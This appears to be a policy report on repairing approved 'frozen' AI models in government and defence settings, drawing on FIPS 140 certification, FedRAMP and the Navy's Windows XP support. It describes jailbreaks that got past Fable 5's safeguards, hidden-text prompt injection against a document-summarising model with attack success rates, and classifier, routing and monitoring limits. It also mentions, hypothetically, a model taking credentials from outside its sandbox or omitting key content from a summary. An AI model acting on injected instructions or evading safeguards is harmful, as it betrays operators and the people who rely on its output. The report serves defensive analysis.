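A case from June 2026 gives an idea of how long a repair takes. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published 18 days later, announced a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The 99 per cent figure applies only to that technique, and attackers may try others. Anthropic was also working under unusual pressure on a service it ran itself, so 18 days may not be typical.

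Delivery adds to the delay. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the 6 August update to Fable 5's biology classifier reached Anthropic's own platform first, with Amazon Bedrock and other cloud hosts to follow. Delivery to an enclave would probably take even longer.

OpenAI describes a different arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company says it runs the safeguards on its classified cloud deployment, can update the classifiers, and has security-cleared staff involved. That could shorten the exposure window considerably without changing the weights. The contract language OpenAI published doesn't mention classifiers, so outsiders can't tell how quickly an update must arrive. The arrangement also gives a supplier the kind of influence over a running system that the department said it feared from Anthropic,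 because the supplier could tighten a filter overnight and block legitimate work.

### Monitoring and routing

Monitoring doesn't block legitimate work, but a monitor that can't intervene, such as the one on Claude Gov, only keeps a record. That record can still reveal attacks spread over many requests, which is partly why Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. Thirty days is short for a frozen version, given that one of Anthropic's own incidents was discovered only after about seven months. In an enclave, the operator can keep logs longer, but it must then protect a growing store of sensitive prompts and pay people to read the alerts.

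Routing sends a risky request to another model instead of refusing it. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cyberattacks or biology, a less capable Claude model can answer it. At launch this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but Anthropic had deliberately set the biology classifier to catch almost every biology question. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting that classifier's constitution and retraining the classifier, which reduced biology-related switches by about 85 per cent.

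In an enclave, routing some prompts to a weaker model requires a second approved model, and the operator's host has to maintain both. The user gets a weaker answer instead of none, but has to know which model produced it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or a weaker model answered them. For the same reason, an operator testing its own system has to record which model answered each prompt.

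### Limits on tools, data and users

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or a file. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that no product can fully remove this risk. A model with tools can be tricked into using them for the attacker, so the possible damage is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The operator or integrator can reduce that damage by removing tools, even if the model remains just as easy to trick.

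A design called CaMeL, described in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), keeps the tools but separates them from untrusted material. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted documents but has no tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against a policy before each tool use. If a hidden instruction changes the address on an e-mail, the software can refuse to send confidential data there. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was much more secure than prompt-based defences or tool filtering on a standard test, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. An integrator could build it around a frozen model if the model writes code well enough to produce the plans.

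Operators can also restrict who uses a model. Anthropic gives Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, only to vetted organisations. Inside an enclave, the operator manages the accounts and can cut off a group of users in a day. Restricting access reduces deliberate misuse, but it doesn't prevent malicious instructions in a stranger's document or the model's own misbehaviour, and anyone cut off loses all of the model's help. Rules about what the model may be used for are weaker still unless software enforces them.

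### Human review and errors on ordinary requests

A filter for weapons questions won't catch a model that leaves a key paragraph out of a summary, or takes credentials from outside its sandbox to finish a routine job. The request and the answer can both look harmless. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a filter's constitution could be extended to cover misaligned behaviour, but they tested only for dangerous knowledge. To catch errors in ordinary work, someone or something has to check the model's facts and actions, and often that has to be a person.

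Review takes a lot of staff time because a reviewer has to read the original to check a summary properly. If a model produces 2,000 summaries a day and each check takes five minutes, the operator needs about 21 people working eight hours a day. The operator can fully check only the summaries that will support a serious decision, but errors in the rest will go unnoticed.

Reviewers can also miss an attack because it isn't visible to them. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out that the view a person inspects may leave out text that the model receives, such as a comment in a file. Displaying that text helps, but the reviewer still has to understand and reject it.

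### A document-analysis model open to hidden instructions

Suppose a defence ministry uses a frozen model to summarise a million files a year. The model can search an archive, save notes and send e-mail. A researcher discovers that it follows instructions written in white text on a white page. Assume that 200 of the files are hostile.

The ministry could filter the files. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 90 cases, and their tests included a defence that detects and removes injected text. Attacks succeeded 2.4 per cent of the time when they tried to give the model a new goal, 9.5 per cent when they tampered with what it observed, and 12.1 per cent when they tampered with the state of the task. At these rates, 200 hostile files would lead to about five successful attacks if they all tried to change the goal, and about 24 if they all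 tampered with the state. The true numbers would depend on the ministry's model and attackers.

The filter would also stop harmless files. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, staff would have to release about 10,000 files a year, while the filter would catch at most 200 hostile ones. Vendors' figures may understate this problem. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that a detector can score well on standard tests by responding to the length or position of a text instead of the attack. The ministry would need to measure false alarms on its own files.

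Alternatively, the integrator could remove the model's ability to send e-mail and save notes, probably within a day. A hidden instruction, however well disguised, could then no longer make the model mail the archive to an outsider. It could still make the model leave out a warning or change a number in the summary, and an analyst might act on the result. Restricting the model to the tools its task normally requires would achieve much less. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, 15.4 per cent of attacks succeeded under such a policy, compared with 17.0 per cent with no defence, because the attackers mostly used the expected tools and altered the values passed to them.

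Restricting the model to trusted files would keep out most attackers. But a trusted colleague may unknowingly forward a contaminated document, and if the model's job is to read documents from outside sources, the restriction would prevent it from doing most of that job.

| Measure | Instruction to send data out | Instruction to falsify a summary | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the files | Stops most attempts | Stops fewer attempts | Harmless files wait for release |
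| Remove sending and writing | Stops it | Does not stop it | Staff send and save results themselves |
| Accept only trusted files | Stops it unless a trusted file carries it | Stops it unless a trusted file carries it | Staff read outside documents without the model |

The ministry should remove the sending and writing tools first, because that is quick and prevents the worst outcome. It can then add a filter and have someone check important summaries against the full text the model received. Some false summaries will still get through. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes an NCSC official who advised that a system unable to tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. If a single false summary could lead to an attack on the wrong target, the ministry shouldn't use this model for that work.

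### Why retraining creates a new version

A filter doesn't change the model, so for any request it lets through unchanged, the model computes the same probabilities p_θ(y | x) as in the acceptance tests. A new system prompt changes the input x in every request, so the operator should rerun its tests, but deleting the prompt restores the earlier behaviour. Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) changes the model's weights θ and can alter the response to any input, including those unrelated to the repair.

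Small add-ons make it harder to say whether a model has been changed. A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights file alone and adds a correction while the model runs. The software uses W + BA in place of a table of weights W, where B and A are much smaller tables that hold the result of the new training. A fingerprint of the original file would still match the approved one, but the model now computes different probabilities, so the combination is a new version for testing purposes.

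Lowet and Kurzeja's experiments show why a frozen model needs fresh tests after an adapter is added. They trained some adapters on documents about careful work, which contained no harmful requests or lessons about values. These adapters made the model easier to jailbreak and less likely to refuse. Other adapters, trained on documents based on Claude's constitution and corrected for the effect of the careful-work documents, raised the defence rate against multi-turn jailbreaks by about 30 percentage points. But they also increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and lowered scores on coding and tool use.

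One practical advantage of an adapter over retraining the whole model is that the operator can set the adapter's strength to zero and get back exactly the version that the evaluators tested.

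## What happened when certified security software could not be patched?

Retraining a frozen model produces a version that no evaluator has tested. Companies that make encryption products have had a similar problem since the 1990s. When US government agencies encrypt data, they have to use products that a laboratory has tested against FIPS 140, a Federal Information Processing Standard. Each certificate covers one exact version, so when a company fixes a security flaw, the safer version has no certificate.

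### What a FIPS 140 certificate covers

A cryptographic module is the part of a product, such as a chip or a piece of software, that encrypts data, creates keys or signs messages. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the programme that validates these modules. The vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test the module, and the two agencies review the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate.

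808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) describes how narrow the tests are. The laboratory checks that the module uses approved algorithms and implements them correctly, that users can erase the keys, and that the module tests itself at startup. At higher levels, the hardware must also resist tampering. The laboratory does not examine the application that uses the module or the people who have access to it.

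The certificate lists the module's version, its vendor and the operating environment in which the laboratory tested it. If the vendor patches the module, the validation still applies only to the old version, according to NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016). Under the rules in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, data encrypted with an unvalidated module counts as unprotected plaintext, even when a federal agency has switched to that module to get a security fix.

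In guidance last updated on 4 December 2026, NIST strongly recommends that agencies patch first and that the vendor get the patched version validated quickly afterwards. But it leaves the decision to each agency because it has neither the information nor the authority to make it.

### How long a new certificate takes

Much internet software uses OpenSSL, a free library, for encryption. Hurst (2026) points out in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that version 3.5 came out in April 2025 with new algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, but its certificate followed only in November 2026, about 19 months later. Even then, customers had to wait for their suppliers. Some manufacturers build the library into their programs, so updating OpenSSL on the computer doesn't update those programs, and the customer needs a new build from the manufacturer.

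Much of the delay comes from waiting for a reviewer. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel network module shows at least 341 days in the government's process up to May 2026, 250 of them before review began. A second sec-certs log, for an Amazon security component, shows at least 377 days, 301 of them in the first waiting stage. These figures exclude the laboratory's earlier testing.

The queue seems to have shortened since then. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 24 November 2026 contains 182 modules. Twelve of the modules it names were at the stage that NIST's *Modules In Process* defines as waiting for reviewers to become available. Eight had been at that stage for less than four weeks. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been there since 2025, one for more than 15 months. The laboratory also has to pay NIST's fee before review can start, so NIST may not be responsible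 for all of that wait.

A module can still spend months in the later stages, when reviewers send questions and the laboratory answers them. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). Six months later, NIST's list still showed it at the comment stage.

NIST shortened the queue partly by checking less. In 2024 it introduced interim certificates, which last two years instead of five. In *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, the testing laboratory atsec attributes their reduced assurance to a less rigorous review. NIST is also trying to automate validation. In *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that reviewers have struggled to keep up with the number of modules and faster software releases.

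### Validated products with known flaws

In 2019 Yubico disclosed a flaw in the FIPS-certified model of its YubiKey, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove who they are. The certified model has to test itself each time it starts, and these tests left predictable data in the memory that supplied random numbers for the next few operations. This weakened security because cryptographic keys and signatures depend on numbers that an attacker can't guess. 808bits notes that the certified YubiKey was weaker than the consumer model sold alongside it.

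Nobody can update a YubiKey's firmware (its built-in software) after the key leaves the factory, so Yubico offered to replace the affected keys. Until a replacement arrived, a customer bound by the federal rules could keep using a validated key with a known flaw or switch to a more secure consumer model without a FIPS certificate. An institution with a frozen AI model has a similar choice, except that the replacement model may behave differently on every task.

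Cloud providers that served federal agencies faced this choice repeatedly. Coggill (2025) says in *The role of FIPS 140-3 in the latest FedRAMP guidance* that past restrictions had prevented organisations from applying critical security updates. Coggill wrote for Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system and offers customers both validated modules and patched versions that have not yet been validated. Canonical therefore had a commercial interest in looser rules, but the government had already described the same conflict in its policy.

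FedRAMP (2025) warned that staying on a validated version of a module often forces an operator to keep outdated versions of other operating system components too. This can increase the total number of serious vulnerabilities even if the module itself is sound. A frozen model can cause the same problem if it runs only on old versions of the serving software or graphics drivers.

### NIST's shorter route for security fixes

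Vendors had to press for a faster way to revalidate a repaired module. *Revalidation in response to CVE* (Deboyser, 2017) records that an industry working group began meeting monthly after a conference talk in 2016. CVE, or Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the public catalogue of software flaws. The group wanted a route that would let vendors make ordinary product updates without a full submission. NIST adopted such a route in May 2018, after two years of work, according to Thales' *Reconciling vulnerability responses within FIPS 140 security certifications* (2018).

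NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* (2025) sets out how much testing each kind of change requires.

| Change to the module | What the laboratory tests | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on security | Requirements that the change affects | Same certificate and expiry date |
| Fix for a published vulnerability | Requirements that the fix affects, plus a short set of standard tests | Same certificate and expiry date, but the flawed version normally comes off it |
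| Less than 30 per cent of security features | Requirements that the changes affect, plus the full set of standard tests | New certificate and expiry date |
| Larger changes | Everything | New certificate and expiry date |

The 30 per cent limit applies separately to each kind of security feature. If a module offers ten approved security services and the vendor changes two, that is a 20 per cent change.

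The route for published vulnerabilities is quick because the vendor may change almost nothing beyond the fix. The laboratory examines every modification, confirms that each one serves the fix and runs the tests that the fix could affect. The vendor doesn't have to meet most of the guidance that NIST has issued since the original validation. NIST handles these cases in separate queues and expects a faster turnaround. Its public list omits them because it includes only submissions that lead to a new certificate, so outsiders can't use the waiting times above to judge how long a security fix takes.

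When NIST accepts the fix, the repaired version becomes the validated one. The flawed version loses its validation unless the vendor can show that users can contain the flaw by following the module's security policy. If it does lose validation, an agency that put off the update to stay compliant is no longer compliant.

NIST can also act before a fix exists. When someone reports a flaw, the two governments and the laboratory investigate it. They can revoke the validation, attach a warning to the public entry or do nothing. Their decision depends partly on how severe the flaw is, how soon the vendor promises a correction and whether the vendor came forward.

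### The historical list

A certificate expires even if nobody finds a flaw. When its term ends, normally after five years, NIST moves it to a "historical" list. An agency can keep using a historical module after assessing the risk itself, but it may not use a module whose certificate NIST has revoked.

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* scheduled all remaining certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to the historical list on 22 September 2026. Ivezic (2026) reported the change in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* as it took effect. The change did not make the old modules easier to break, but agencies may no longer use them in new systems. They may still use them in existing systems, which gives them time to replace the modules.

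The deadline caused trouble for voting machine manufacturers, who may start work with an active module and find that it has become historical before they finish certification. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Use of Historical Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-2 Cryptographic Modules* (2026) explains that a vendor cannot resubmit a historical FIPS 140-2 module, so the manufacturer may have to switch to a different one, which is slow and expensive. The commission will consider historical modules case by case in systems submitted before 1 January 2027, provided the manufacturer justifies its choice in writing and shows that the cryptography still meets current standards. After that date, the commission will accept only active modules in new submissions.

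If someone finds a flaw in a historical FIPS 140-2 module, the vendor can still patch it, but the ban on resubmission prevents the patched module from regaining a certificate under the old standard.

### FedRAMP's preference for the patched version

In January 2025, FedRAMP took a clearer position than NIST's rule about plaintext would suggest. It generally prefers a module without known flaws to a validated one when a cloud provider can't have both. Its policy distinguishes an "update stream", which delivers the latest patches, validated or not, from a "validated module stream", which delivers only certified versions. Providers must declare which they use by default, because switching is difficult and costly.

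FedRAMP reasoned that a patch often leaves the tested cryptography unchanged, such as when a vendor adapts the module to new hardware or updates another component it depends on. Most of the earlier test results then still apply. Even when a patch changes the cryptography, FedRAMP generally prefers it to a version with known defects. This is a judgement about risk, and FedRAMP gave no figures comparing breaches under the two approaches.

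The policy lets a provider keep the validated version if other measures already contain the flaw. Providers must keep evidence that each new major version was submitted to NIST's validation programme within six months of release, and they must give agencies complete information about the versions in use. If they can't install a fix, they must record how they will deal with the flaw.

FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) keeps this approach in the programme's current rules. Depending on the class of service, providers may, should or must use modules with active validations or update streams of those modules. In October 2026, FedRAMP clarified that an update stream doesn't cover newly added algorithms, because nobody has validated them in that module. The rule is therefore less help with the move to quantum-resistant encryption. By December, only 23 of the 854 validation records that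 Hurst had collected covered either of the two main quantum-resistant algorithms.

### Common Criteria and unchanged products

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. Its certificates also cover specific versions, but it has a procedure called assurance continuity for products that change. The developer writes an impact analysis that lists each change and its effect on the evaluated security functions. If the certification body agrees that the changes are minor, it extends the certificate to the new version, usually without a new evaluation. If they are major, a laboratory evaluates the product again and reuses any earlier results that still apply.

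Extending a certificate in this way doesn't show that the product can withstand attacks invented since the first evaluation. Some national bodies, including Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, therefore offer a reassessment, in which a laboratory tests the unchanged product against current attacks. A frozen model needs the same kind of test against new jailbreaks.

FIPS 140 similarly lets a vendor renew the certificate of an unchanged module if the module meets NIST's current guidance and passes the full set of standard tests again.

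### Why retraining is harder to check than a patch

Suppose a program crashes when it receives a message longer than 1,000 characters. The programmer adds a line that rejects such messages. Shorter messages pass the check and follow the same path as before. A reviewer can compare the old and new code, find the functions that depend on the changed line, and test those.

This method can fail because parts of a program can share memory. In the YubiKey, a self-test meant to improve security reduced the randomness of numbers that another part of the device used later. But an engineer who notices the problem can find its cause and fix it without changing the rest of the program.

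In a language model, the same weights produce answers to very different questions. Suppose a developer takes a small training step to make a safe answer y₀ to a jailbreak x₀ more likely. To a first approximation, the step changes the log-probability of any answer y to any other prompt x by

η ∇_θ log p_θ(y | x) · ∇_θ log p_θ(y₀ | x₀).

Here η is the size of the step. Each ∇_θ term lists how strongly each weight affects the log-probability of that answer. The dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding the results. The total is exactly zero only if the two answers depend on different weights or the effects happen to cancel. Neither is likely in a large model, so a repair to one answer changes almost every other answer at least slightly.

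Most of these changes may be harmless, but nobody can identify the harmful ones by inspecting the new weights. Lowet and Kurzeja found the harm in their careful-work adapters only by testing them. A laboratory reviewing a software fix can confirm that the vendor changed nothing else, but it can't confirm this for a retrained model.

The 30 per cent rule also has no sensible equivalent for model weights. Further training can change every weight by a tiny amount and barely affect the answers, while a small adapter can change how often the model refuses. Evaluators could count the test prompts that get a different answer, but the percentage would depend on the prompts they chose.

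Cryptography is also easier to test than an AI model. An encryption algorithm such as AES has one correct output for a given key and message, and NIST runs a server that lets vendors automate these tests for every release. An AI model can summarise a text well in many different ways, and tests can easily miss its rare failures. If retraining introduced a serious error that occurred once in 10,000 requests, a test with 1,000 prompts would miss it about 90 per cent of the time, but an operator with 10,000 requests a day would see it about once a day.

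### What frozen models can borrow from these rules

FedRAMP's preference for the patched version applies fairly well to repairs around a model. An operator who removes a tool or adds a text pattern to a filter can see exactly what changed and reverse it if necessary. A retrained classifier is harder to predict because it is itself a model, but it can only block text or let it through, so testers can measure how often it misses attacks or refuses legitimate requests. An institution could install any of these repairs first and complete the formal tests by a fixed deadline.

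FedRAMP's preference for an unvalidated patch doesn't carry over to a replacement model. FedRAMP could favour the patch because much of the earlier evidence usually still applied to it. Far less of the evidence about an old model applies to a retrained one, which is more like the new algorithms that FedRAMP excludes from update streams. An operator should test the replacement before relying on it. Until then, the operator can't treat the old model's approval as evidence that the model is still safe to use, because the approval came before the flaw was known.

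NIST's separate categories would be useful for AI models too. An official who can only approve or forbid a model has a strong incentive to leave a doubtful approval in place, because forbidding the model would stop work that depends on it. A status like "historical" would let existing users continue for a time but keep the version out of new systems. A public warning could list the tasks to avoid until evaluators have tested a replacement.

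The institution also needs enough evaluators to avoid long delays. Anthropic followed Mythos 5 with versions 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months. If an institution had submitted Mythos 5 for approval on its release and the process had taken 377 days, as it did for Amazon's component, two newer versions would already have been available when the model entered service. NIST's interim certificates are one way to shorten such a wait, but an institution that copies them should also keep their shorter expiry date, because a less thorough review gives it less reason to trust the model for years.

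## How did defence departments manage old systems with known flaws?

The FIPS 140 rules apply to single products, but defence departments also have to decide what to do when a whole system, such as a ship's command network or an aircraft, has a flaw that nobody can fix soon. Usually they keep the system running and record the flaw. The US military has done this with old versions of Windows and with weapons, and its experience is a useful guide to what might happen to a frozen model with a known fault.

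### How an authorized system carries a known flaw

A central security office first tells everyone who runs the affected software about the flaw and sets a deadline for fixing it. The office then collects reports on who has installed the fix. The Navy Cyber Defense Operations Command did this for Windows fixes through "vulnerability alerts", according to the U.S. Navy's *Windows XP Eradication Efforts* (2014).

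A system owner who can't meet the deadline writes a plan of action and milestones, which lists the open flaws, the steps for fixing them and the date for each step. If the system also breaks a rule in the meantime, such as a ban on unsupported software, the owner asks a senior official for a waiver. The authorizing official then decides whether the system may keep running and, if so, accepts the remaining risk in writing.

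The U.S. Navy's April 2014 order, *Navy Systems Continuing to Operate with Windows XP or Older Operating Systems*, put systems that could not run Windows 7 in Category I, the most serious grade of vulnerability. If a Category I weakness was discovered after an official had authorized a system, and the owner couldn't correct it within 30 days, the owner had to seek an interim authorization. A frozen model with a newly discovered jailbreak is in a similar position.

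A notice about a flaw helps only if the system's owner can install a fix in time. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, describes one weapon programme whose officials were supposed to install patches within 21 days of release. Fully testing a patch for that system could take months. Some deployed systems can receive patches only when they return to particular places.

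Flaws also accumulate when repairs are slow. If testers find λ flaws a year and each stays open for W years on average, about λ × W flaws are open at any time. With 20 new flaws a year, a system has about one open flaw if its owner always meets the 21-day rule, and ten if each repair takes six months. In a frozen model, a flaw in the weights stays until someone replaces the model, so at the same rate 60 would accumulate in three years. Compensating controls may contain many of them, but someone has to maintain each control.

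A plan of action only records what someone intends to do, so unless another person later tests the system, the plan can appear to be on track while the flaw remains. A waiver removes the immediate pressure to fix the flaw, and when it expires, the easiest course is to grant another.

Secrecy can prevent an authorizing official from seeing all of the risk they accept when they sign for a weapon. The department typically classifies vulnerabilities in fielded weapons as Top Secret or higher. Officials who assessed weapons across the department told GAO that they could not share specific vulnerabilities with other programmes. Staff on one heavily connected weapon said it was only as secure as its weakest link, but they weren't allowed to know the flaws of the systems it connected to.

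Defence departments have good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, since a list of them would be very useful to an enemy. But secrecy can harm even new systems. Experts told GAO that designers could repeat a flawed design because they had never heard that it caused trouble elsewhere.

### Windows XP in the US Navy

Microsoft released Windows XP in 2001, stopped selling it in 2010 and ended free support on 8 April 2014. The Navy knew the date well in advance. The Department of the Navy's *DON Application Compatibility With Windows 7 Operating System* gave owners of shore-based applications until January 2013 to make them work with Windows 7, and owners of tactical applications until September 2013. Owners who couldn't meet these deadlines had to request a waiver.

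In May 2013 the U.S. Navy's *Moratorium on Microsoft Windows XP and All Prior Versions* required shore systems to move to Windows 7 or later by the end of the year. It also barred managers of those systems from negotiating support contracts for XP. Ships were exempt until the Navy issued separate instructions.

The ban on support contracts was presumably meant to force managers to migrate, but it didn't work. On 9 April 2014, the day after free support ended, the Navy announced that it had negotiated paid support with Microsoft. The support covered only shore systems with an approved waiver and a migration plan, and their owners had to share the cost. Owners without a waiver had until 2 May to ask for one, and from 9 May the Navy could disconnect any system that still had none.

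By September the Navy had set a new deadline of 30 April 2015 for everything ashore. It described the Microsoft agreement as "minimal vulnerability support" and expected ships to need that support for longer. Microsoft supplied security fixes, and the Navy put them in a central store for system owners to download.

In June 2015, the Navy extended the deal. It agreed to pay Microsoft $9,149,000 to support Windows XP and three products from 2003 until July 2016, according to the official notice reproduced in ClearanceJobs' *Department of Defense Contracts Valued at $6.5 Million and Above*. Options could extend the work to June 2017, more than three years after free support ended, and raise the contract's total value to about $30.8 million. The Navy held no competition because only Microsoft could do the work.

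CIO's *The US Navy's warfare systems command just paid millions* (2015) reported that about 100,000 workstations were still running XP or one of the other products in May 2015. The extension therefore cost about $91 a machine, which Defense One's *Navy forks over $9.1 million for XP support* (2015) noted was less than the price of a new operating system for each one. If the Navy used every option and the number of machines stayed the same, the whole contract would cost about $308 a machine. Neither figure includes the migration, which the Navy still had to pay for.

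The Navy had removed XP from its main office network by then. The machines still running it included "critical command and control systems" on ships and on land, with connections to both the unclassified and the secret military networks. A Navy spokesman said that older applications depended on the old versions of Windows, and that the Navy needed support until it had modernised or phased out those applications.

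The same could easily happen with an AI model. An integrator writes instructions, tools and tests for one version, and staff get used to how it behaves. After a few years, replacing the model means also reworking all of that, and the amount of rework grows the longer the operator waits.

The U.S. Navy tried to plan further ahead for Windows 7. In April 2015, almost five years before Microsoft was due to end support, its *Planning and Guidance for Migration from Microsoft Windows 7* (2015) told programme managers to budget for the move in the 2018 cycle. From October 2017 the Navy would refuse requests to buy equipment with Windows 7. It also barred individual commands from negotiating their own extended support.

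Ten months later a new order replaced this one. The Pentagon wanted everyone on Windows 10 by 31 January 2017, so managers who had been planning for 2020 now had less than a year. The U.S. Navy's *Guidance for Migration from All Legacy Versions of Windows Operating Systems* (2016) let the Navy's information chief approve waivers for up to 12 months past the deadline. Longer waivers needed approval from the chief information officer of the whole department. Because the limit ran from the deadline and not from the date of the waiver, the Navy's official could not keep renewing waivers. The offices that sponsored and managed each system had to find the money.

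The main office network still missed the target. In 2018, the U.S. Navy sent the first in a series of messages telling the network's users about plans for the move to Windows 10. The Navy's *Enforcement of the Navy and Marine Corps Intranet (NMCI) Windows 10* (2020) reports that in December 2020 it stopped leaving users to install a routine upgrade to a newer release of Windows 10 themselves and began to impose it.

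### What GAO found in weapon systems

Weapons are harder to patch than office computers. For its 2018 review, GAO read reports of cybersecurity tests on selected weapon systems from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials from nine major programmes. It chose the nine to represent every service and to include heavily connected weapons, so the interviews can't show how common flaws are across the whole department. Most of the weapons were still in development, and the programmes may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service.

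The department's testers had found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years. Two people took an hour to get into one system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

One programme had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment when the next test team arrived. The team used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Programme officials said they had identified a solution but that for some reason nobody had implemented it, and they blamed contractor error. On another system, testers exploited ten vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified.

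GAO selected these two cases, so they don't show how many known flaws the department leaves open overall. The usual explanations for delay don't apply to the first case, because programme staff knew about the flaws and what to do about them. Nobody seems to have checked the system between the two tests.

Several programme officials were confident in their security because of the protections they had installed, but had no test results to support that confidence. Others dismissed bad results as unrealistic, saying the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. The test organisations and the National Security Agency rejected this argument. A real attacker could spend months or years on a system, while most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team got only 41 hours.

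GAO has returned to the subject in its yearly reviews of weapon programmes, most recently in *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers 104 of the most expensive. Fewer major programmes than the year before had completed key cybersecurity assessments ahead of the decisions those assessments should inform. Among programmes on a faster route, meant to deliver within five years, four of 19 (21 per cent) had done so or planned to, compared with three of 12 (25 per cent) a year earlier. The low share in both years matters more than the fall, which means little with so few programmes.

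Some programmes leave cybersecurity testing until late. The Air Force plans to run two key cybersecurity tests on the B-52 bomber's new engines after production has started. GAO warns that this leaves less time and money to fix what the testers find.

The department also has fewer people to do the work. More than 48,000 employees, 6.3 per cent of its workforce, received approval to leave under a resignation scheme in the first half of 2025. One weapon programme lost 38 per cent of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of those who left. The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing shrank even more. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, the defense secretary ordered it cut from 126 civilian posts to 30, and by February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the faster route.

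GAO heard in 2018 that experienced testers tended to leave for much higher salaries in private companies. An institution that needs evaluators for its frozen models may have the same trouble keeping them.

### From periodic authorization to continuous monitoring

The Risk Management Framework, which the Pentagon adopted in 2014, was supposed to keep an authorization current after the official signed it. It had six steps: put the system in a risk category, select protections, install them, assess them, authorize the system and monitor the protections. The rules therefore already required monitoring when GAO's auditors read about the 19 uncorrected flaws.

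On 24 September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace the old framework, which it criticised for relying too much on "static checklists and manual processes". Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the department wants to move away from "snapshot in time" assessments. The new construct covers five phases of a system's life: design, build, test, onboarding and operations. Automated monitoring starts when the system enters service, and dashboards alert staff to threats. The department wants this monitoring to keep authorizations constantly up to date, and wants offices to reuse one another's assessments.

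Monitoring can greatly reduce the time it takes to find a known flaw in a system. If an official reviews the system every three years and somebody publishes a flaw in its software at a random moment, the next review will be 18 months away on average. A program that compares the installed software with a catalogue of known flaws every night would find the flaw within a day. If testing and installing the fix then takes six months, the system is exposed for about six months instead of 24. Any further reduction has to come from faster testing and installation.

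There is little evidence so far that the Pentagon's changes have shortened repairs. The department's announcement gave no repair times for the old framework and no target for the new one. GAO's 2026 cybersecurity figures cover when programmes run their tests, and they reflect guidance from before the latest changes. It would be unfair to expect results from a framework barely a year old, but the department could show whether repairs have become faster by publishing the median time from notice to repair before and after the changes.

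GAO's earlier findings are a reason to be especially cautious about dashboards. On one weapon, the intrusion detection software detected the test team, but its warning light was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. On several others, the system logs recorded the attack, but nobody read them. One team deliberately crashed a system, and its operators did not suspect an attack because it often crashed on its own.

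An AI model is also harder to monitor automatically than ordinary software. A scanner can identify a known flaw in a web server from its version number, but when it checks a frozen model, it will find the approved file unchanged and report no problem. To learn whether a new jailbreak works, someone has to try it on that model, with its actual instructions and filters. An operator could run such tests every week from a growing collection of attacks, which would be more useful as continuous monitoring than checking the file.

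### The case for tolerating old systems

In 2015, the U.S. Navy was still paying Microsoft for Windows XP, a 14-year-old operating system. Hackett (2015), in *Why the U.S. Navy is still paying Microsoft millions for Windows XP*, defended the decision, arguing that the alternatives were much more dangerous. Letting the contract lapse would have left critical systems open to attack, and the Navy might have botched a rushed move to a new operating system.

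GAO noted that a bad patch, which is inconvenient in an e-mail system, could be catastrophic in an aircraft or missile. Some systems are so fragile that even looking for flaws is risky. In one test, the team had to stop for safety reasons after scanning the system.

Replacements also bring new faults and tend to arrive late. The Air Force plans to replace the ageing original engines on the B-52, an aircraft designed in the 1950s. Design testing found that uneven airflow into the new engines affected their performance, so engineers had to redesign the inlet. Partly for this reason, the programme was nearly two years behind schedule for starting full development. GAO put the average time for major programmes to deliver a new capability at more than 12 years. A commander who gives up an old system on the date its replacement was due may have neither for a long time.

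These are strong arguments for keeping a system in service while its replacement is properly tested, but weaker ones for keeping a frozen AI model with a serious flaw. Microsoft was still sending the Navy fixes that corrected the faulty code on its old XP machines, and nobody can correct a model's weights that way. The model's owner is closer to the position the Navy feared, which one of its documents described as having vulnerabilities "with no patches to protect the systems".

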